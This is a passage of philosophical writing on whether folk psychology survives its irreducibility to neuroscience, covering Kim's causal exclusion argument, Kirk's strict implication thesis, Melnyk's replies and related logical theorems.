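The causal version of the argument is harder to answer. Block suggests that a category can be good for prediction without causing anything. After examining a few pens, we can be fairly sure that the next one won't dissolve in ink, but it does not follow that being a pen has effects of its own. If beliefs were like that, we could still predict Anna's behaviour from what she believes, but we would be wrong to say that her beliefs made her act.

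### Reaching for a glass

Kim's most influential argument, the causal exclusion argument, is that irreducible mental states could not make anyone act. According to a passage that Beakley (2002) quotes in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Kim thought the problem arises from our ordinary idea of causal explanation and requires little metaphysics.

Suppose that Anna is thirsty and reaches for a glass of water. The argument then runs as follows:

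1. Anna's thirst causes her arm to move, and it does so because it is thirst.
2. Any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. In this case, activity in Anna's brain sends signals down her nerves to the muscles of her arm.
3. Being thirsty is neither identical nor reducible to having that brain activity.
4. An event has no more than one sufficient cause, unless it is a real case of overdetermination.
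5. The movement of Anna's arm is not a case of overdetermination.
6. So her thirst does not cause her arm to move, which contradicts the first step.

The second step is the causal closure of the physical. If the physical is causally closed, a physiologist who traces the causes of the movement back through Anna's nerves will never need to mention anything non-physical. Kim thinks that a physicalist who rejects closure has gone back to Descartes's dualism.

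An effect is overdetermined when it has two causes and either would have been enough alone, as when two stones hit a window at the same instant. If Anna's thirst and her brain activity overdetermined her arm's movement, her thirst would have moved her arm even without the brain activity, which would be telekinesis. The two can't be partial causes either, like ice and careless braking in a car crash, because then the brain activity would not have been enough on its own to move her arm. So if her thirst can't be reduced to brain activity, it seems either to cause nothing or to be a redundant cause.

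In *A Gap in Kim's Eliminative Argument for Reductionism*, Mooneyham describes how Kim, in a 2005 book, extends the same reasoning to cases where one mental state causes another. Suppose Anna's thirst makes her decide to get up. Her decision depends on some brain state, so her thirst can produce the decision only by producing that brain state. But the brain activity underlying her thirst already produces that brain state.

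The simplest answer is that her thirst and the brain activity are the same thing. If you drop a lighted match into a glass of water, it makes no sense to ask whether the water or the H₂O put it out. But Kim's question is about properties, so being thirsty would have to be the same property as having a certain kind of brain activity. That identity would be a bridge principle, and a nonreductive physicalist can't accept it.

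*The myth of non-reductive materialism* also discusses whether mental events might cause movements by depending on the brain activity that causes those movements. Anna's thirst might then make her reach in the same way that heating a kettle makes the water boil, even though the underlying process consists of molecules moving faster. Kim was not sure that this would solve the problem. In any case, he thought that it required laws connecting thirst with particular kinds of brain activity, and so led back to reduction.

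### Why the truth of folk psychology is at stake

The exclusion argument threatens more than the jade argument does, because people use folk psychology to say *why* someone acted. Suppose a guest has also asked Anna for water. Her neighbour says she reached for the glass because she was thirsty and not because of the guest. He means that her thirst moved her and her wish to please the guest did not. If both states are irreducible and the exclusion argument is sound, neither moved her arm, so what he says about her thirst is false even though she was thirsty. Every other everyday explanation of a bodily movement by a belief or desire would be false for the same reason.

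It could even be false that Anna was thirsty. If a state counts as thirst only if it tends to make people drink, then a state with no effects is not thirst. The result would be full eliminativism, and it would not depend on Churchland's complaints about how little folk psychology explains.

The neighbour presumably means more by "because" than that Anna wouldn't have reached if she hadn't been thirsty. That weaker meaning might save his explanation, since it can be true even if thirst does nothing. Without the thirst, her brain would have been in a different state. But the same kind of claim holds where there is no causation. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, yet the storm wouldn't have come if the barometer hadn't fallen, at least if we imagine the weather being different too.

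Kim himself rejects the third step, that thirst is irreducible. He thinks human agency and morality require mental states to have effects in the physical world.

Pereboom and Kornblith conclude that nonreductive materialism is still the best account of how the special sciences are related. Kim reads them as rejecting his principle that a mental state has exactly the causal powers of its physical realiser. It is hard to reject this principle without letting new causal powers appear from nowhere. *Nonreductive Physicalism* describes one view that might help, on which mental states are wholly constituted by physical things but need not be identical with them.

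Anna's glass, for example, is made of molecules, but it isn't identical with that collection of molecules, because the glass would survive losing a chip from its rim. Both the glass and the molecules press on the table, but the table doesn't bear two weights. If Anna's thirst consists in brain activity in a similar way, the two may not be rival causes either. The fourth step would then apply only to separate causes.

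Kim could reply that the glass is an object, whereas he is asking about properties. He wants to know whether the fact that Anna's brain state is thirst makes any difference beyond its being that brain state. The answer depends on whether nonreductive physicalists can explain how having that brain activity *amounts to* being thirsty. The exclusion argument is strong if they can't, because thirst then looks like something added to the brain activity. If they can explain it, it is much less clear that the two compete as causes.

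### Functional reduction

Kim later developed a model of reduction meant to supply this explanation. It starts by defining a mental state by its causal role. Thirst, for example, might be the state that lack of water usually produces and that makes a creature look for something to drink. Scientists then find out which physical state plays this role in humans, and how it does so. Once they have, nothing further needs explaining, because being thirsty is just being in a state that plays this role.

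A functional reduction doesn't need a bridge principle as an extra premise, as Nagel's model does to link temperature to molecular energy. The link between thirst and the brain follows from the definition of thirst together with what scientists discover. Multiple realisation is not a problem, because a different state can play the role in Martians. Exclusion is not a problem either, because Anna's thirst on this occasion is just the brain state that plays the role, and has that state's effects.

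Kim thinks that beliefs and desires reduce in this way. According to a review of his 2005 book *Physicalism, Or Something Near Enough* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he argues that it would be incoherent to deny beliefs to something that functioned and behaved exactly as we do. The reviewer answers with imaginary cases from other philosophers. One is a marionette that looks and behaves like a person while Martians control it from a distance. Another, which the reviewer offers more tentatively, is Blockhead, a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Many people think neither has beliefs. These cases count against defining belief by outward behaviour. They are weaker against Kim if a belief's role includes how it interacts with other states inside the head, because a lookup table contains nothing that interacts as our beliefs do.

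The model does not cover the whole mind. In a passage quoted in Earley's *How Philosophy of Mind Needs Philosophy of Chemistry*, Kim says that the intrinsic felt qualities of experience can't be defined by a causal role, and that they are therefore irreducible and have no effects. When Anna is thirsty, the state that makes her look for water would then be reducible, but the dry, unpleasant feeling in her mouth would not, and it would cause nothing. If she said that she drank because of how her mouth felt, and meant the feeling itself, she would be wrong. Kim accepted this result and did not eliminate the feelings, so he ended up with a form of dualism about them.

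Beliefs and desires are easier to reduce functionally, as Kim requires, than by the derivation Nagel described. Because they are multiply realisable, folk psychology could fail to reduce to neuroscience by Nagel's standard and still meet Kim's. In that case, Kim's dilemma gives us no reason to call folk psychology false.

However, functional reduction can't rescue folk psychology if nothing in Anna's head does roughly what a belief is supposed to do. Even if something does, a physicalist may not have to call the result a reduction. Robert Kirk argues that the physical facts can guarantee the mental facts without any laws or identities connecting the two.

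## Kirk's argument that a physicalist can refuse both

Robert Kirk argues that physicalists can keep the mind without reducing it. In the 1970s he introduced philosophers to zombies, imaginary creatures that are physically exactly like us but have no conscious experience, and used them to argue against physicalism. He later decided that the idea of a zombie is incoherent. He was writing about physicalism and "strict implication" by 1982, according to his PhilPeople publication list.

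Kim requires laws or identities, but Kirk thinks the rules for using words can be enough, just as the positions of five trees settle whether the trees form a certain pattern.

### P, Q and strict implication

Kirk uses P to stand for all the truths that could be stated in the vocabulary of a completed, true physics, joined with "and". P covers every particle at every time, including those in Anna's brain, in her front door and in whoever is knocking on it.

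Melnyk (2014), in a review of Kirk's book *The Conceptual Link from Physical to Mental*, reports that this imagined physics must describe and explain the basic workings of human beings without relying on psychological notions. Otherwise the thesis could be empty, because if the finished physics included beliefs, P would already include Anna's belief.

Q is the conjunction of all true statements in psychological language about the individuals whose existence P provides for, such as "Anna thinks someone is knocking". Kirk's *strict implication thesis* is that P strictly implies Q. Perna, reviewing Kirk's *Zombies and Consciousness*, says Kirk means that "P and not-Q" is inconsistent, or incoherent in some other way, for broadly logical or conceptual reasons.

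This connection is stronger than a law of nature. Someone who says that a lump of sugar did not dissolve in hot water may be describing a world with different laws, but she does not contradict herself. She would contradict herself if she said that four trees stand at the corners of a square with a fifth at its centre, but that the trees do not form a quincunx, because that pattern is a quincunx. Kirk thinks that a person who accepted every physical truth but denied that Anna had any thoughts would be making the same sort of mistake, though it would be much harder to detect.

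In *Raw Feeling* (1994), Kirk illustrates the strict implication thesis with a story about a creator who has finished making everything physical. According to dualists, nobody has any thoughts or experiences yet, so the creator must still add them. If the thesis is true, people already have them and the creator has nothing to add.

Kirk counts the thesis as empirical because the statements in P merely happen to be true, even though what they imply is a matter of logic and concepts. If people thought with immaterial souls, the physical truths would not imply that Anna thinks anything. Physicalism also requires a further claim, because the physical truths might imply everything about Anna even if the world also contained angels. Kirk therefore adds that nothing exists except what P strictly implies to exist.

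### Redescription

Physicalists think that everything is physical. Kirk infers that they must regard every other true description of the world as another way of describing what physicists describe. His example in *The connection from physical to mental* (2013) is a pebble. A pebble is an aggregate of atoms and smaller particles, and if you have the aggregate, you have the pebble. Saying that there is a pebble on the path *redescribes* something that a physicist could have specified by the locations and states of particles. Kirk says that "Victoria loves Albert" likewise redescribes part of what a list of particles could have specified, although a reader would learn little about Victoria from the list.

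A redescription, in this sense, needs nothing to be true beyond what the physical description specifies. So the physical description can't be true while the redescription is false, which is how Kirk gets from redescription to strict implication.

Diaz (2014), in another review of *The Conceptual Link from Physical to Mental*, reports two of Kirk's examples. In the first, if we know where the five trees stand, "there is a quincunx of trees" adds nothing, but "there is a quincunx of apple trees" adds something, because the positions don't determine the species. The second is a list of black pixels with their coordinates. The list determines that the picture shows a reclining cat, but not that the cat is Zoë, who belongs to Kirk's household.

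Unlike "quincunx", which can be defined in terms of positions, "reclining cat" has no definition in terms of coordinates. The pixels still determine what the picture shows, because the rules for using the words let us apply them to some arrangements and not others. Kirk thinks that mental truths follow from physical truths in the same way, and that this requires no translation of "believes" into the language of physics.

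The example of Zoë also shows why P has to cover so much. The pixels alone don't settle which cat sat for the picture, but a description of the whole world would. Similarly, the state of Victoria's neurons may not settle that it is Albert she loves, since Albert is outside her head. P also describes Albert, so it could imply what people love and believe even if no description of their brains could.

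### Why a sufficient condition is enough

For P to imply that Anna thinks someone is knocking, P only has to include a sufficient condition for applying that mental description to her. The condition does not also have to be necessary, and Melnyk explains that this is why Kirk thinks he can do without psychophysical identities.

Take the generalisation about wanting p and doing q again. Write W for wanting p and believing that doing q will bring it about, N for a neural condition, B for a pattern of bodily movement and D for doing q. A derivation of the generalisation from neuroscience would need these premises:

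1. W → N (a bridge principle from the mental states to the neural condition)
2. N → B (a law of neuroscience)
3. B → D (a bridge principle from the movement to the action)

Premises 1 and 2 together yield W → D. Kirk's thesis requires links from the physical to the mental, such as N → W. If N → W replaces premise 1, the derivation fails, because some people who want p and have the relevant belief may be in a different neural condition, which the law in premise 2 does not cover. There may well be such people if mental states are multiply realised.

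Multiple realisation can therefore prevent a reduction without giving us reason to doubt that people want things. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and a huge number of these look like cats. There is probably no useful way to pick those out in terms of pixel coordinates, but we can still be certain that a particular picture shows a cat.

Kirk doesn't have to settle whether a list of physical conditions like Fodor's, joined with "or", could restore the two-way link, because Anna's wanting p depends on the condition she is actually in, not on the others in the list. Even a complete list might not give a two-way link that holds in every possible world. Kirk allows that physicalism is only contingently true, so he can accept that in some other possible world a spirit wants p without being in any physical condition.

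If the generalisation is true, P does imply it in one sense. P covers everyone who ever lives, so if it implies what each of them wants and does, it also implies any true summary of those cases. But this isn't reduction in Nagel's sense, because the derivation starts from all the facts about the universe instead of from the laws of neuroscience, and it explains the pattern no better than a complete list of gas samples would explain the ideal gas law.

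### What the argument leaves open

The strict implication thesis does not show that folk psychology is true. Q contains only true statements, so an eliminativist can accept the thesis and say that Q contains nothing about beliefs. Similarly, the physical truths about early modern Europe may imply that courts condemned people for witchcraft, but they don't imply that any of those people were witches.

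Physicalists can even use the thesis to reject an everyday claim about someone's mind. If P does not imply that Anna thought someone was knocking, she did not think so. A physicalist who follows Kirk must therefore say either that the physical truths imply a mental state or that the state does not exist, whereas Kim's choice was between reducing the state and saying that it does not exist. If the physical truths can imply something that doesn't reduce, the lack of a reduction is not by itself a reason to think that Anna had no such belief.

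Kirk has separate reasons for rejecting eliminativism. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of his textbook *Mind and Body* (2003), he asks whether we should be realists or eliminativists about the states of everyday psychology. He says the book has given strong reasons to resist eliminativism, and also some objections to what he calls "industrial strength" realism, such as Fodor's theory of a language of thought. In *Raw Feeling*, he discusses eliminativism before he introduces strict implication, while considering whether the notion of raw feeling, his term for the felt side of experience, is sound. That order is sensible because the strict implication thesis can't help anyone who has not first given reasons to think that some mental statements are true.

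Kirk also thinks that everyday psychology assumes rather little about what goes on inside people. Perna quotes him as requiring only that some processes in a system amount to the system working out its own response to the situation as it assesses it. If Kirk is right, an eliminativist has to show that no processes in Anna do this, which is harder than showing that her brain does not store sentences.

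Kirk contrasts realism with eliminativism, so extending his argument to the choice between "false" and "only marginal" is a reconstruction. On this reconstruction, strict implication removes one reason for calling an irreducible folk psychology false, but it does not show that folk psychology matters to science. P presumably implies many truths about weeds too, and those truths don't matter to botany. Kirk would probably reject "marginal" as well, since Diaz reports that he thinks higher-level descriptions explain things that physical and neural descriptions cannot. But that claim about explanation doesn't follow from strict implication.

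### The replies to Kim

Kirk (1996), in *How physicalists can avoid reductionism*, uses strict implication to answer four parts of Kim's case.

Kirk replies that when Kim criticises Davidson, he assumes without examination that the strict implication thesis is false. The assumption may come in when Kim argues that the event in Anna's brain would have had the same effects if it had kept its physical properties and not been a belief. If the physical truths strictly imply that the event is a belief, we can't coherently suppose that it isn't one while keeping all those truths fixed, just as we can't suppose that the pixels stay where they are and the picture of the cat disappears. Kim can still ask which of the event's properties make a difference to its effects, but he can't support his answer by imagining that the event isn't a belief.

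Kirk says that Kim's conclusion about multiple realisation, that physicalists should expect local reductions, is much stronger than his reasoning warrants. A physicalist who accepts multiple realisation only has to say that each creature in pain is in some physical condition that is enough for pain. Whether all humans in pain share one such condition is a further question about human brains, and Kim himself allowed that they might not.

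Kim also argued that only laws linking particular mental properties to particular physical ones could explain why the physical truths determine all the truths. Kirk replies that this can be explained without such laws. No law of nature connects the positions of the five trees to their forming a quincunx, yet it is clear why the positions determine the pattern. According to Diaz, Kirk's 2013 book compares looking for something to attach the mental to the physical with looking for glue to stick things to themselves.

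Jürgen Schröder objected in 2006 that strict implication has the same weakness as the loose kind of supervenience that Kim attacked. Because P describes the entire universe, the thesis implies nothing directly about Kim's example of a universe that differs from ours by one hydrogen atom.

A physicalist could answer this by appealing to redescription. "Anna is thirsty" redescribes only part of what P specifies, and that part does not include an atom in deep space. If a description of that part implies that she is thirsty, so does any larger description that includes it. This reply assumes that a smaller set of physical facts is enough, which goes beyond the thesis about P and Q, but physicalists presumably believe it anyway.

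Kirk's remaining reply concerns causation. Kim assumed that anyone who rejects identities between mental and physical states has to accept "supervenient causal relations", in which a mental state has its effects by depending on a physical state that has them. Kirk thinks there is another option. He accepts the causal closure of the physical, and says in *Physicalism*, another chapter of *Mind and Body*, that every bit of brain research reinforces it. But he denies that the mental cause and the physical cause compete.

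The reviewer of Kirk's 2013 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses a party to illustrate this. Seven people are dancing and drinking at Bob's house, and a neighbour rings the police. We can say that the neighbour rang because there was a party, or because seven people were dancing and drinking next door. Nobody thinks the call therefore had two separate causes, because the party was nothing in addition to those people dancing and drinking. Kirk says that the higher-level cause involves no more than the lower-level cause, although the two descriptions need not pick out identical things.

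Diaz doubts that this saves mental causation, because on Kirk's account mental properties have no causal powers of their own, and she thinks nonreductive physicalists wanted the mind to have such powers. But everyday explanations may not require these powers. When Anna's neighbour says that she reached for the glass because she was thirsty and not because of her guest, what he says can be true if talk of her thirst redescribes activity that led to the movement and talk of her wish to please the guest redescribes activity that did not. He is not claiming that thirst adds a force to those in her neurons.

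Kirk's answer to Kim depends on the unusual idea that a cause described in mental terms and one described in physical terms can fail to be identical without being distinct. The party and the cat picture are plausible examples, but they don't explain how this is possible.

### Implication that nobody can work out

In the same 2013 book, Kirk calls the relation between P and Q "logico-conceptual entailment". He holds that the physical truths entail the mental ones for logical and conceptual reasons, but that we may be unable to know this *a priori* (by reasoning alone). Kirk had already argued in *Physicalism and strict implication* (2006) that strict implication is a better basis for physicalism than a priori entailment.

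Kirk disagrees with two groups of philosophers. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson think that if physicalism is true, a perfect reasoner who knew P could deduce all the mental truths from it. Others, influenced by Saul Kripke, think mental states are necessarily connected to physical or functional states by identities we have to discover, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Kirk thinks the second view is not enough for physicalism, because even a dualist can accept that the physical truths necessitate the mental ones.

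It sounds paradoxical that P could entail a truth by logic and concepts when even a perfect reasoner could not deduce that truth from P. Kirk explains this with Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen a colour. When she first sees red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Kirk says that we learn what an experience is like only by having it, and that we have special concepts for describing experiences from our own point of view. Mary could not have deduced a truth that she lacked the concepts to grasp. That limit is due to her position as a knower, so the physical truths could still determine what seeing red is like.

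Mary's problem is less serious for beliefs than for experiences. Anna's neighbour can know that she thinks someone is knocking without having had any special kind of experience himself.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts redescription but doubts that it leads to entailment. Perhaps "Bob is anxious" is true exactly when Bob is in a certain brain state, because of causal facts that nobody can learn by reflecting on the concept of anxiety. The sentence would then redescribe the brain state, but we could not use logic or concepts to rule out Bob being in that state without being anxious. If Kirk replies that the rules of language include those causal facts, he seems to be taking the Kripkean position that he rejects.

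Melnyk makes a similar point about water and H₂O. This objection is a good reason to doubt that Kirk's view is new, but it does not help the eliminativist. If "Anna thinks someone is knocking" is true and redescribes physical facts, its truth requires nothing beyond those facts, whatever we call the connection.

### Zombies

If zombies are possible, the strict implication thesis is false, because P could then be true in a world where nobody has any experiences. Perna describes how Kirk tries to show that the idea of a zombie is incoherent. Kirk argues against the view that we are conscious because our experiences have special non-physical qualities. On this view, brain activity causes these qualities and they have no physical effects, yet we can notice them and think about them.

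Kirk imagines that he has a zombie twin called Zob, and that a change in the laws of nature makes Zob's visual brain processes produce constantly changing pictures on the soles of his feet. The pictures have no influence on Zob's brain, so he can't notice, compare or remember them. Similarly, brain activity produces the supposed non-physical qualities, but they have no effect on it, so we have no more access to them than Zob has to his pictures. But on the view Kirk is attacking, we do have access to the qualities, so the view contradicts itself. Kirk argues that if zombies were coherent, this view would be coherent too.

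The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Kirk underestimates Russellian monism. Russellian monists say that physicists tell us only what matter is disposed to do, for example that a mass attracts other masses and resists acceleration. They think something mental, or close to mental, underlies these dispositions, so that consciousness is part of what makes matter behave as it does. In a zombie world, something wholly non-mental would underlie the same dispositions. Zombies would then be possible even though our own experiences have effects, and Kirk's argument about the pictures would not apply.

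This objection threatens the thesis more as a claim about how thirst feels than as a claim about beliefs. Chalmers, who defends the possibility of zombies, says that a creature could have the psychological side of the mind without conscious experience. A zombie Anna might then still think that someone was knocking. So Kirk could be wrong about zombies and still be right that the physical truths imply what people believe.

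### Whether this is reduction after all

Andrew Melnyk argued in 1998 that Kirk's thesis either fails to guarantee physicalism or makes the mind reducible to the physical. In *Can Physicalism Be Non-Reductive?*, Melnyk (2008) gives a general version of the argument and includes Kirk among those who base their physicalism on the claim that the physical facts determine the mental facts.

Melnyk argues that determination alone is not enough for physicalism, because it might be a brute fact about two quite different things. G. E. Moore thought goodness depends on natural properties in this way without being a natural property itself, and someone could say the same about the mind without being a physicalist. A physicalist therefore has to explain why the physical facts determine the mental ones. But Melnyk thinks every explanation suggested so far is arguably a reduction.

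Kirk replied in 2001 that Melnyk's argument depends on two mistaken assumptions, and that his own position avoids reductionism in any nontrivial sense. Redescription does seem to distinguish Kirk's view from one like Moore's. Moore thought that the natural facts determine goodness but that goodness is something further, whereas a picture of a cat is nothing more than the arranged pixels.

Whether the explanation is a reduction depends on what "reduction" means. For Melnyk, a view is reductive if it would let us explain mental phenomena, in principle, entirely by physical phenomena, at least some of which occur at the same time as the mental ones. One of his examples is a car engine's being on, which is its being in some state or other that explains why the car moves when it is in gear, the brakes are off and someone presses the pedal. In a particular car, a complicated physical state plays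 this role because of the laws of physics, so the physical facts explain why the engine is on.

Melnyk does not claim that such cases are reductions on the model philosophers took from Nagel. Engines can be on in physically different ways, and no bridge principle has to link being on with a single physical state. If Kirk must accept only the kind of reduction found in these cases, folk psychology could still be irreducible to neuroscience in Nagel's sense. That would be no more reason to deny that Anna has beliefs than to deny that engines are ever on.

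In 2014 Melnyk asked whether redescription is possible without identities. If being water is the same as being H₂O, it is clear why "the glass contains water" redescribes a glass of H₂O. He finds it hard to see how else redescription could work. He argues that a physical condition could be enough for thirst only if thirst is a suitable kind of property, and he takes thirst to be a functional property, like an engine's being on.

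Kirk asks only for a sufficient condition, so he leaves open the possibility that thirst could also occur in some radically different way, perhaps in a creature made of ectoplasm whose states play a role no physical state could play. Melnyk sees no reason to take this possibility seriously, and he suspects that without it, Kirk's physicalism is not a substantively new position.

Melnyk accepts Kirk's point that the logic of implication requires only a sufficient condition, but he wants to know what makes the condition sufficient. The cat picture does not settle this. We can say that the pixels are enough because of the rules for using the words "picture of a cat", or because being a picture of a cat just is having some arrangement or other that looks a certain way. But Melnyk identifies thirst with a functional property, not with a kind of neural activity. Even if he is right, it does not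 follow that anyone can derive folk psychology from neuroscience.

Schröder also argued in 2006 that if we judge reduction by Kim's functional model instead of Nagel's, strict implication does entail a reduction of the mental, apart from the felt qualities of experience. Suppose P implies that some state of Anna's brain plays the role of thirst. If being thirsty is just being in a state that plays that role, then her thirst has been reduced in Kim's sense.

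Much of this seems right. Melnyk reports that Kirk thinks physicalists have to accept some kind of functionalism about conscious states. In *Zombies and Consciousness*, Kirk builds his account of conscious perception on a "basic package" of capacities, which are to:

- initiate and control one's own behaviour,
- acquire and retain information about one's surroundings,
- interpret that information,
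- assess one's situation,
- choose between courses of action,
- have goals.

These describe what a system can do rather than what it is made of, and a functional reduction starts from that kind of description.

Kirk could answer that Kim's model begins with a definition of thirst, while the strict implication thesis doesn't require that anyone can define thirst or work out the implication. This answer is correct, but in practice his approach may differ little from Kim's, because anyone who tries to show that a brain state is enough for thirst will probably have to describe what thirst does.

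So Kirk's physicalist may have to accept that beliefs and desires reduce in Kim's sense, although they don't reduce in Nagel's. Kirk would then be less opposed to reduction than he claims, but he would not be an eliminativist. Melnyk, who believes that physicalism is reductive, does not think everyday explanations are false either. A stray baseball can explain why a window shattered even if a physicist could explain the same event by the behaviour of particles, and he thinks mental states can explain behaviour in the same way. An eliminativist would still have to show that the two kinds of explanation conflict.

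## Why irreducible does not mean incompatible

Two theories can fail to support each other without disagreeing. A bus timetable doesn't follow from a weather forecast, but the forecast doesn't contradict the timetable either. To see whether folk psychology and neuroscience could be related like this, let N now be a true and completed neuroscience, F folk psychology, and B the true statements that link their terms. There are three possibilities:

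- F reduces to N if N and B together entail F.
- F is incompatible with N if N and B together entail not-F.
- N leaves F open if N and B entail neither.

If folk psychology cannot be reduced to neuroscience, neuroscience may still refute it or may leave open whether it is true. Irreducibility alone therefore does not show that folk psychology is false.

Not-F is also a modest claim, because folk psychology contains many generalisations and F is false if even one of them is. Eliminativists claim that nobody has beliefs, so they need N and B to entail that stronger claim.

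The statements in B need some restriction. If folk psychology is true, then so is the sentence "if there are neurons, folk psychology is true". That sentence contains terms from both theories, and together with neuroscience it entails folk psychology. If folk psychology is false, a similar sentence together with neuroscience entails that it is false. Nagel rules out such sentences by requiring independent support for the premises of a reduction.

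The word "every" allows another trick. If there are no witches, "every witch has a glass skull" is trivially true. But nobody could use the absence of glass skulls to show that there are no witches, because the only reason to accept that every witch has one is that there are no witches. "Every witch has powers from the devil" is different, because people can accept it as part of what "witch" means before they know whether witches exist. B should contain only statements like this one, which specify when a term applies and which we could accept without first deciding whether F is true.

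### Theories with no words in common

Suppose that B is empty, and that neuroscience has terms only for neurons and the like while folk psychology has terms only for beliefs and desires. If each theory is consistent, they can hardly contradict each other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Abraham Robinson, which ten Cate and Comer (2025) state in *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*. The theorem covers any two theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not" as applied to individual things. Two such theories contradict each other only if some sentence in their shared vocabulary follows from one and its negation follows from the other.

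This is easy to see when the theories share no terms. Suppose N is true in one possible situation, and F is true in another that contains equally many things. We can pair off the things in the two situations and describe a third, with one thing for each pair. Each thing has the neural properties of the pair's member from the first situation and the mental properties of the member from the second. N and F are both true in the third situation because the neural and mental properties are arranged as before. Without linking statements, nothing rules this situation out.

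The construction requires the two situations to contain the same number of things, and this is not always possible. Logicians usually count "is identical to" as a logical word that every theory may use, and a theory can use it to say how many things exist. For example,

∃x ∃y ¬(x = y)

means that there are at least two things. Przybocki, Toledo and Zohar (2025), in *Characterizing Sets of Theories That Can Be Disjointly Combined*, give sentences of this kind for "at least n", "at most n" and "exactly n". A theory on which exactly two things exist contradicts a theory on which at least three do, even if they have no other word in common. Computer scientists run into this problem when they combine theories to check software. A theory of strings of eight 0s and 1s, for instance, has room for only 256 things.

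In a stranger example from ten Cate and Comer, one theory sorts everything into pairs, and the other uses a different relation to sort everything into pairs and a single group of three. In a finite universe, they can't both be true, because the first is true only if the number of things is even and the second only if it is odd. But no first-order sentence in their shared vocabulary expresses that the number of things is even, so Robinson's theorem fails if we consider only finite universes. In an infinite universe, both theories can be true.

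This caveat doesn't matter much for folk psychology. Neither folk psychology nor neuroscience sets an upper limit on how many things exist, and two consistent first-order theories without such a limit can both be true of an infinite universe.

A more important complication is that the real theories do share some words, such as "arm" and "before", and that most philosophers accept some linking statements. The theorem then says something about where a conflict would have to appear. If F and B together contradict N, there is a sentence about brains or bodies that follows from F and B and that N refutes. It might say, for instance, that brains contain a certain kind of structure. So it is fair to ask anyone who claims that neuroscience conflicts with folk psychology what this sentence is. (Generalisations that hold only "other things equal" are hard to put into first-order logic, so the theorem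 is a guide to the real case and not a proof about it.)

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A statement that links a belief to a neural condition C can treat C as necessary for the belief or as sufficient for it. C is necessary if everyone who thinks someone is knocking is in C, and sufficient if everyone who is in C thinks someone is knocking.

To show from neuroscience that people lack the thoughts folk psychology attributes to them, eliminativists need a condition that is necessary for having those thoughts. If nobody can think that someone is knocking without being in brain state C, and neuroscientists find that nobody is ever in C, then nobody has ever thought that someone was knocking. But if C is merely sufficient for that thought, the absence of C doesn't rule the thought out, just as a ring without jadeite may still be jade because it is made of nephrite.

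Kirk needs only a sufficient condition, and it needn't be a single neural state.

A full reduction needs C to be both necessary and sufficient for a belief, because folk psychology treats beliefs as causes and effects. To derive what a belief makes people do, neuroscientists need C to be necessary for it, as in the derivation about wanting p and doing q. To derive the generalisation that people who hear a knock think someone is at the door, they have to show that hearing the knock puts people in C and that C is sufficient for that belief.

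| Claim | What C must be | What neuroscientists must find |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the belief | Necessary for the belief | Nobody is in C |
| The physical facts guarantee that someone has the belief | Sufficient for the belief | Someone is in C |
| The generalisations about the belief reduce | Necessary and sufficient for the belief | Laws about C that match the generalisations |

If we can't find a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, we can't make the reduction. But that failure doesn't give eliminativists the necessary condition they need, and it doesn't affect Kirk's sufficient condition.

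### A belief with two neural realisers

A small invented example shows how N can leave F open. Suppose that folk psychology consists of one generalisation:

- **F:** Whoever thinks someone is knocking turns towards the door.

Suppose neuroscientists have found two patterns of brain activity, which they call red and blue. For simplicity, suppose also that folk psychology and neuroscience both use the phrase "turns towards the door".

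- **N:** Whoever is in the red pattern turns towards the door, and so does whoever is in the blue pattern.
- **B:** Whoever is in the red pattern thinks someone is knocking, and so does whoever is in the blue pattern.

In one possible situation, there are only two people: Anna, who is in the red pattern, and her neighbour, who is in the blue one. Both think someone is knocking and turn towards the door, so N, B and F are all true. A second situation also includes Carla, who is in neither pattern. She thinks someone is knocking but doesn't turn, so F is false. N and B are still true, because they don't cover people like Carla. Since N and B can be true whether F is true or false, they entail neither F nor its negation, so F is consistent with this neuroscience but can't be reduced to it.

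Suppose the neuroscientists then establish that nobody thinks someone is knocking without being in the red or the blue pattern. That rules Carla out, and F now follows from N and B. Fodor would object that a statement linking the belief to "red or blue" is not a law, so this is not a proper reduction. Churchland and Churchland would be less troubled, because they think temperature also has a different physical basis in different cases. In a gas, it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, the particles oscillate, and their energy keeps switching between kinetic and potential. A very hot plasma has no molecules, and in a vacuum, temperature consists in how radiation is distributed over wavelengths. Nobody concludes that the science of heat is irreducible. The dispute about lists therefore affects whether F reduces, but F is not false on either view.

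Other discoveries would refute F. Suppose neuroscientists find a green pattern that is also sufficient for believing that someone is knocking, and find that people with this pattern stay in their chairs. N and B then entail that F is false, and folk psychologists would have to correct their generalisation. But this argument depends on people with the green pattern having the belief, so it can't show that there are no beliefs.

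An eliminativist needs a different discovery. Suppose we accept that nobody can think someone is knocking unless her brain contains a structure S, and neuroscientists find that no brain contains S. It follows that nobody thinks someone is knocking. But Anna is in the red pattern, and according to B, whoever is in the red pattern thinks someone is knocking. These premises contradict one another, so at least one is false. An eliminativist will say that the red and blue patterns only make people turn round and aren't sufficient for a belief. A defender of folk psychology will say that belief doesn't require S. Both responses are consistent, so logic alone can't settle which premise to reject.

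Nineteenth-century scientists faced a similar choice about the stars. Known mechanical and chemical sources of energy could have kept a star shining for a few tens of millions of years at most, but geological evidence pointed to a history of billions of years. Churchland and Churchland recall that Lord Kelvin was prepared to accept the shorter timescale for the stars. The conflict arose from the false assumption that stars had no other source of energy, and physicists resolved it when they discovered the energy in atomic nuclei. A clash between an established science and a less fundamental one may therefore be due to a false assumption about how they connect.

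### Whether dependence brings reduction back

Many physicalists say that the mental supervenes on the physical but does not reduce to it. A theorem by the logician Evert Beth seems to threaten this combination. Johan van Benthem explains in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) that supervenience appeals to philosophers because it offers a "harmony" between two realms without defining one in terms of the other. But supervenience closely resembles what logicians call *implicit definability*, and Beth proved that in first-order theories, whatever is implicitly definable also has an explicit definition.

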